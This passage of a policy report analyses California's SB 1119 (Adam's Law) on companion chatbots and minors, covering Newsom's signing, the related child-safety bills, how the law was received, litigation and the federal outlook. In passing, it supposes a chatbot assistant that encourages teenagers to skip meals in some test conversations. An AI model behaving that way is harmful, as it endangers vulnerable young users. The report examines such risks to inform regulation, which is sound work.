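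Other provisions will require more work from OpenAI. Its letter describes quiet hours, study hours and break reminders but no two-hour daily limit. The law also requires memory to be off for 13- to 15-year-olds unless a parent allows it. The letter's list of provisions that OpenAI supports leaves out the default time limits, the penalties and the families' right to sue. The letter closes by calling implementation a chance to "improve key provisions", so the company may ask legislators for further changes.

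## Why did Newsom sign this bill, and what has happened since?

Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, 2026, the day after it reached him. He could have waited until September 30, according to California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026). He had vetoed AB 1064 eleven months earlier, and in the signing remarks that reporters quoted, he did not explain why this bill was different.

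California governors must state their objections when they veto a bill but don't have to give reasons for signing one, so the best evidence about Newsom's motives is indirect. It comes from comparing SB 1119 with his 2025 objection and with the other bills he signed the same day.

### The ceremony and the 13 bills

Newsom signed the bill at the Bay Area Discovery Museum, a children's museum near San Francisco, with his wife, several legislators and Maria Raine present. Some speakers cried, and several lawmakers had taken their children out of school to attend, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids From Technology* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters story. "This is all personal," said Newsom, who has four children and said he wanted to throw their devices away almost every day. He said parents "can't compete" with the engineering and the algorithms.

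His written statement was more general. "Innovation comes with responsibility and protecting our children comes first," he wrote, in a passage quoted in MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). That could apply to any of the 13 bills on children and technology in the package. Besides SB 1119, the most important were:

- **AB 1709**, which makes social media companies either stop offering "addictive" features, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, to users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.
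- **AB 2**, which makes large social media companies liable for negligently harming children, with penalties of up to $1 million per child, according to Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).
- **SB 867**, which bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. CalMatters reported that the ban lasts four years.

Newsom had also signed two bills on AI auditors that week. One, which appears to be AB 1405, creates a state registry of auditors, who must be financially independent of the companies they audit. If it is AB 1405, Adam's Law will probably rely on that bill's rules for auditors' independence and competence instead of setting its own.

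### Does the law avoid the ban Newsom feared?

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he thought its broad restrictions could unintentionally end minors' access to chatbots. SB 1119 mostly avoids this problem by changing what a company must do about a chatbot that sometimes fails.

Suppose a company tests an assistant in 10,000 simulated conversations with teenagers, and in three it encourages the teenager to skip meals. If the assistant met AB 1064's definition of a companion chatbot, the company would have had to eliminate the problem or stop offering the assistant to minors, because it would have known the assistant was capable of prohibited behavior. Under SB 1119, the company must document the risk and take reasonable measures to reduce it, but can then release the product.

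The default settings also limit teenagers' use without ending it. A 15-year-old can use a chatbot for two hours a day even if no parent opens the settings. Smaller companies don't need an audit until 2032, so they have less reason to turn teenagers away to avoid the cost.

But the exemption for companies that bar minors works in the opposite direction. Most companies have to determine their users' ages either way, so a small companion app with few teenage users could save a lot of money by barring them.

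California also demands more than other states. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), by three lawyers at DLA Piper, says that no other American law requires companion chatbot companies to assess the risks to children comprehensively or undergo independent child safety audits. It also describes the default time limits as unique. A company that finds these duties too expensive could exclude teenagers in California and keep serving them elsewhere.

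OpenAI seems unlikely to do that. It had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers three weeks before the signing, and it praised the law for combining protections with "continued access to useful AI tools". Newsom had argued in his veto message that teenagers must learn to use AI, and that argument applies most to general assistants. SB 1119 resolves his objection well for those products. It may leave teenagers with fewer dedicated companion apps, but Newsom had less reason to protect those, and he was willing to ban chatbot toys outright.

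### Other explanations for the signature

The toy ban suggests that Newsom's worry about bans was narrower than his veto message implied, or that it had weakened. AB 1709 also points this way. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged him to veto that bill because it would effectively ban social media for everyone under 16. That slightly overstates the bill's effect, since companies can still offer accounts without the restricted features (The Dispute Index, *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits*, 2026). Newsom could also have reasoned that teenagers need AI skills more than infinite scroll. Still, if young people's access to technology had been his main concern, he might have hesitated over AB 1709, so other things may have influenced him too.

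Newsom vetoed AB 1064 during "a massive lobbying push from tech companies", according to SFGate, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Gavin Newsom Seeks to Rein in the AI Wild West*. In 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, and Newsom signed it. This sequence fits the theory that he signs bills the industry can accept.

But OpenAI and Newsom may both have liked the bill because companies could comply with it and still keep their teenage users. Newsom also signed AB 1709 over the objections of Meta, whose spokesperson told the Associated Press that personalization is how the company shows teenagers relevant and age-appropriate content. If Newsom had been unwilling to oppose large technology companies, he would probably have vetoed AB 1709 first. OpenAI's endorsement must have made SB 1119 easier to sign, since it was hard to call the bill unworkable when the maker of ChatGPT supported it. But the endorsement doesn't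 show that he would have refused to sign without it.

Steyer told CalMatters that this was "Big Tech's Big Tobacco moment" and that the backlash had arrived. Ted Lempert, the president of Children Now, said the public had become more worried and that "really horrific events" had pushed policymakers to act. Both men campaigned for the bill, so they had an interest in saying the public was on their side.

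Meta's settlement that August is better evidence. Meta agreed to settle with California and 28 other states as a trial began over claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. CalMatters puts the settlement at up to $17 billion and the Associated Press at up to $18 billion. Meta denied wrongdoing. A settlement of that size, secured partly by California's own Attorney General, made strict rules for technology companies look less radical than they had a year earlier.

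However, more than 150 bereaved parents had appealed to Newsom in 2025, and he vetoed AB 1064 anyway. Public concern helps explain why he wanted a strong child safety law in 2026, but not why he signed SB 1119 after vetoing AB 1064.

The approaching end of Newsom's term mainly explains the timing. He had promised to develop a chatbot bill in 2026, and this was the last session in which he could keep the promise. Daily Journal's *Newsom faces final decisions on AI, social media bills* (2026) described the hundreds of bills on his desk as his one major remaining task. Newsom can't run for governor again, but that was already true when he vetoed AB 1064, so it doesn't by itself explain why he signed SB 1119.

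He is also a possible presidential candidate in 2028, and at the ceremony he contrasted California with Washington. "We're going to again lead the nation, but the bar is pretty damn low," he said. He may well have wanted to impress a national audience, but that would have been an equally good reason to sign AB 1064.

The change in the bill's text has the most direct support of these explanations, because Newsom had said what he objected to in the earlier bill and legislators then removed it.

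### How people received the law

Contra Costa News' *Governor signs social media warning label and nudification legislation* (2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed" in Newsom after the 2025 veto. But in 2026 she joined him at the museum. She said society designs cribs and car seats to be safe but had handed children technology without expecting the same of it.

In an August statement published by the California State Senate, the bill's authors described it as the country's most comprehensive digital protection for children who use chatbots. The comparison by Tobey and colleagues partly supports this claim, since several of the law's requirements exist nowhere else. However, the law is weaker than New York's bill on simulated relationships.

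Public criticism of the package focused more on AB 1709 than on Adam's Law, and some news coverage made Adam's Law sound stricter than it is. CalMatters reported that if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator "will be required to alert parents", but the operator can connect the child to a crisis line instead. A mother who has read such coverage might link her account to her son's and make the dangerous mistake of taking the absence of an alert as a sign that he is safe.

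CalMatters also asked whether the 13 laws would work in the headline of its report on the ceremony. Newsom's own argument gives one reason to doubt that Adam's Law will. If parents can't compete with engineers, a law that relies on them to link accounts and manage settings will often fail to help. The time limits and memory restrictions are sensible exceptions because they apply even when parents do nothing.

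Teenagers may also try to get around the limits. CalMatters cites a recent survey in which nearly a third of teenagers said that talking with an AI companion was at least as satisfying as talking with friends. A teenager who feels that way and reaches the two-hour limit on one chatbot can open another, since each company can count only the time spent on its own service. The limits can still help, because many teenagers will stop when they reach one, and those who switch have to start again with a chatbot that knows nothing about them.

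The law's effect will be hard to measure even after July 2027, when most of its duties begin. OpenAI introduced many of its protections for teenagers before the law required them, and Character.AI had already barred minors. If fewer children come to harm, researchers will have to separate the law's effect from that of changes the companies made earlier under pressure from lawsuits and the public.

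### Lawsuits over California's other child safety laws

Nobody appears to have sued to block Adam's Law so far. Technology companies and their trade association have challenged at least three other California laws meant to protect children online, and some of their arguments could reappear in a case about chatbots.

The newest cases concern AB 1709. On November 4, Google, Meta and TikTok filed separate federal lawsuits against Attorney General Rob Bonta to block the law before it takes effect in January, according to The Dispute Index. Lecher (2026) reported in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* that Meta argues the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech". Google stresses parents' right to choose, and TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users.

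The companies argue that AB 1709 violates the First Amendment, and they also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. The Section 230 argument would be harder to use against Adam's Law, because a chatbot's replies come from the company's own system and not from another user. The First Amendment argument would apply more easily, but courts would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as the company's speech.

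The state has done better in an older case over SB 976, a 2024 law that restricts personalized feeds for minors. In August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block those restrictions while the case continues, because the companies challenging the law had not shown that they were likely to win on free speech grounds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and asked for the restrictions to be paused in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok, YouTube ask judge to block California's addictive feed law* (2026).

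Adam's Law borrows SB 976's standard for determining a user's age when the age signal doesn't settle the question. The motions that Davila denied concerned only the feed restrictions, so a victory for the companies on that issue would not remove the age standard, although it could encourage them to attack other parts of the law.

The third dispute is about a 2025 law that requires mental health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that the trade association NetChoice accuses the state of forcing companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. Adam's Law also requires companies to give users messages, including a notice that the chatbot is an AI system. That notice is easier to defend than a mental health warning because nobody disputes that ChatGPT is an AI system, while researchers still argue about how much social media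 harms children.

No one has sued over Adam's Law, but that is only weak evidence that companies accept it. Google, Meta and TikTok sued over AB 1709 about two months before it was due to take effect. If opponents of Adam's Law follow a similar schedule, they might not sue until the spring of 2027. OpenAI would find it awkward to join them after urging Newsom to sign, but a trade association could sue without OpenAI.

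### Preparing for January and July 2027

The first deadline is January 1, when companies must begin determining users' ages or else give every user the protections for children. For chatbots in web browsers, much depends on the Attorney General's proposed regulations under SB 976. A company that builds its system around the proposal may have to change that system if the final wording differs.

Another bill in the September package may extend the age signal to websites, so that fewer chatbot companies would need to ask for a face scan or an identity document. CalMatters describes the bill as expanding and revising age-checking requirements, which fits AB 1856, Wicks's proposal for that extension.

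The Attorney General also has to set up the consumer complaint system. The first audits aren't due until 2029, so until then prosecutors will have to rely largely on complaints, lawsuits, news reports and their own investigations to find out which companies are breaking the law.

Companies have until July to put most of the other protections in place. Smaller companies have more to build than OpenAI does, and some may bar minors instead. Their decisions will be the first real test of whether the law amounts to a ban for some products.

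### The federal government and other states

Congress could override Adam's Law by passing a national law that replaces state rules on AI. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws but leave state child safety protections in place.

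Adam's Law seems to fit that exemption, but the exemption covers only the draft that officials were to recommend, and Congress can ignore that draft. The order contains no similar exemption for the task force's lawsuits. A court challenge would still need a legal basis, such as a conflict with the Constitution or a federal statute, because an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

At the signing, Newsom called the failure of Congress and the president to protect children "an abomination", according to Lost Coast Outpost. Steyer made a similar complaint that week.

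The legislators who wrote California's technology bills hope other states will copy them, California Courts Newsroom reported. Many states have already passed their own laws. Tobey and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 state laws on companion chatbots and note that some of California's rules on reducing risks to children resemble those in other states. A state that copied California would mainly be adding the risk assessments, audits and time limits.

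Companies are trying to influence what these states adopt. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that Google was pushing for loopholes in such laws while helping to write them, and that technology companies wanted wording that would exempt some of their key products. This makes it more plausible that Google also took part in the SB 1119 negotiations, as OpenAI's spokesperson claimed, but it doesn't show what Google asked for in California.

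The definition of a companion chatbot would be an obvious place for such an exemption. California's definition can include general assistants, but another state could copy every protection in Adam's Law and apply them only to products marketed as companions. That law would not protect a teenager who, like Adam Raine, started using a general assistant for homework and later began to confide in it.
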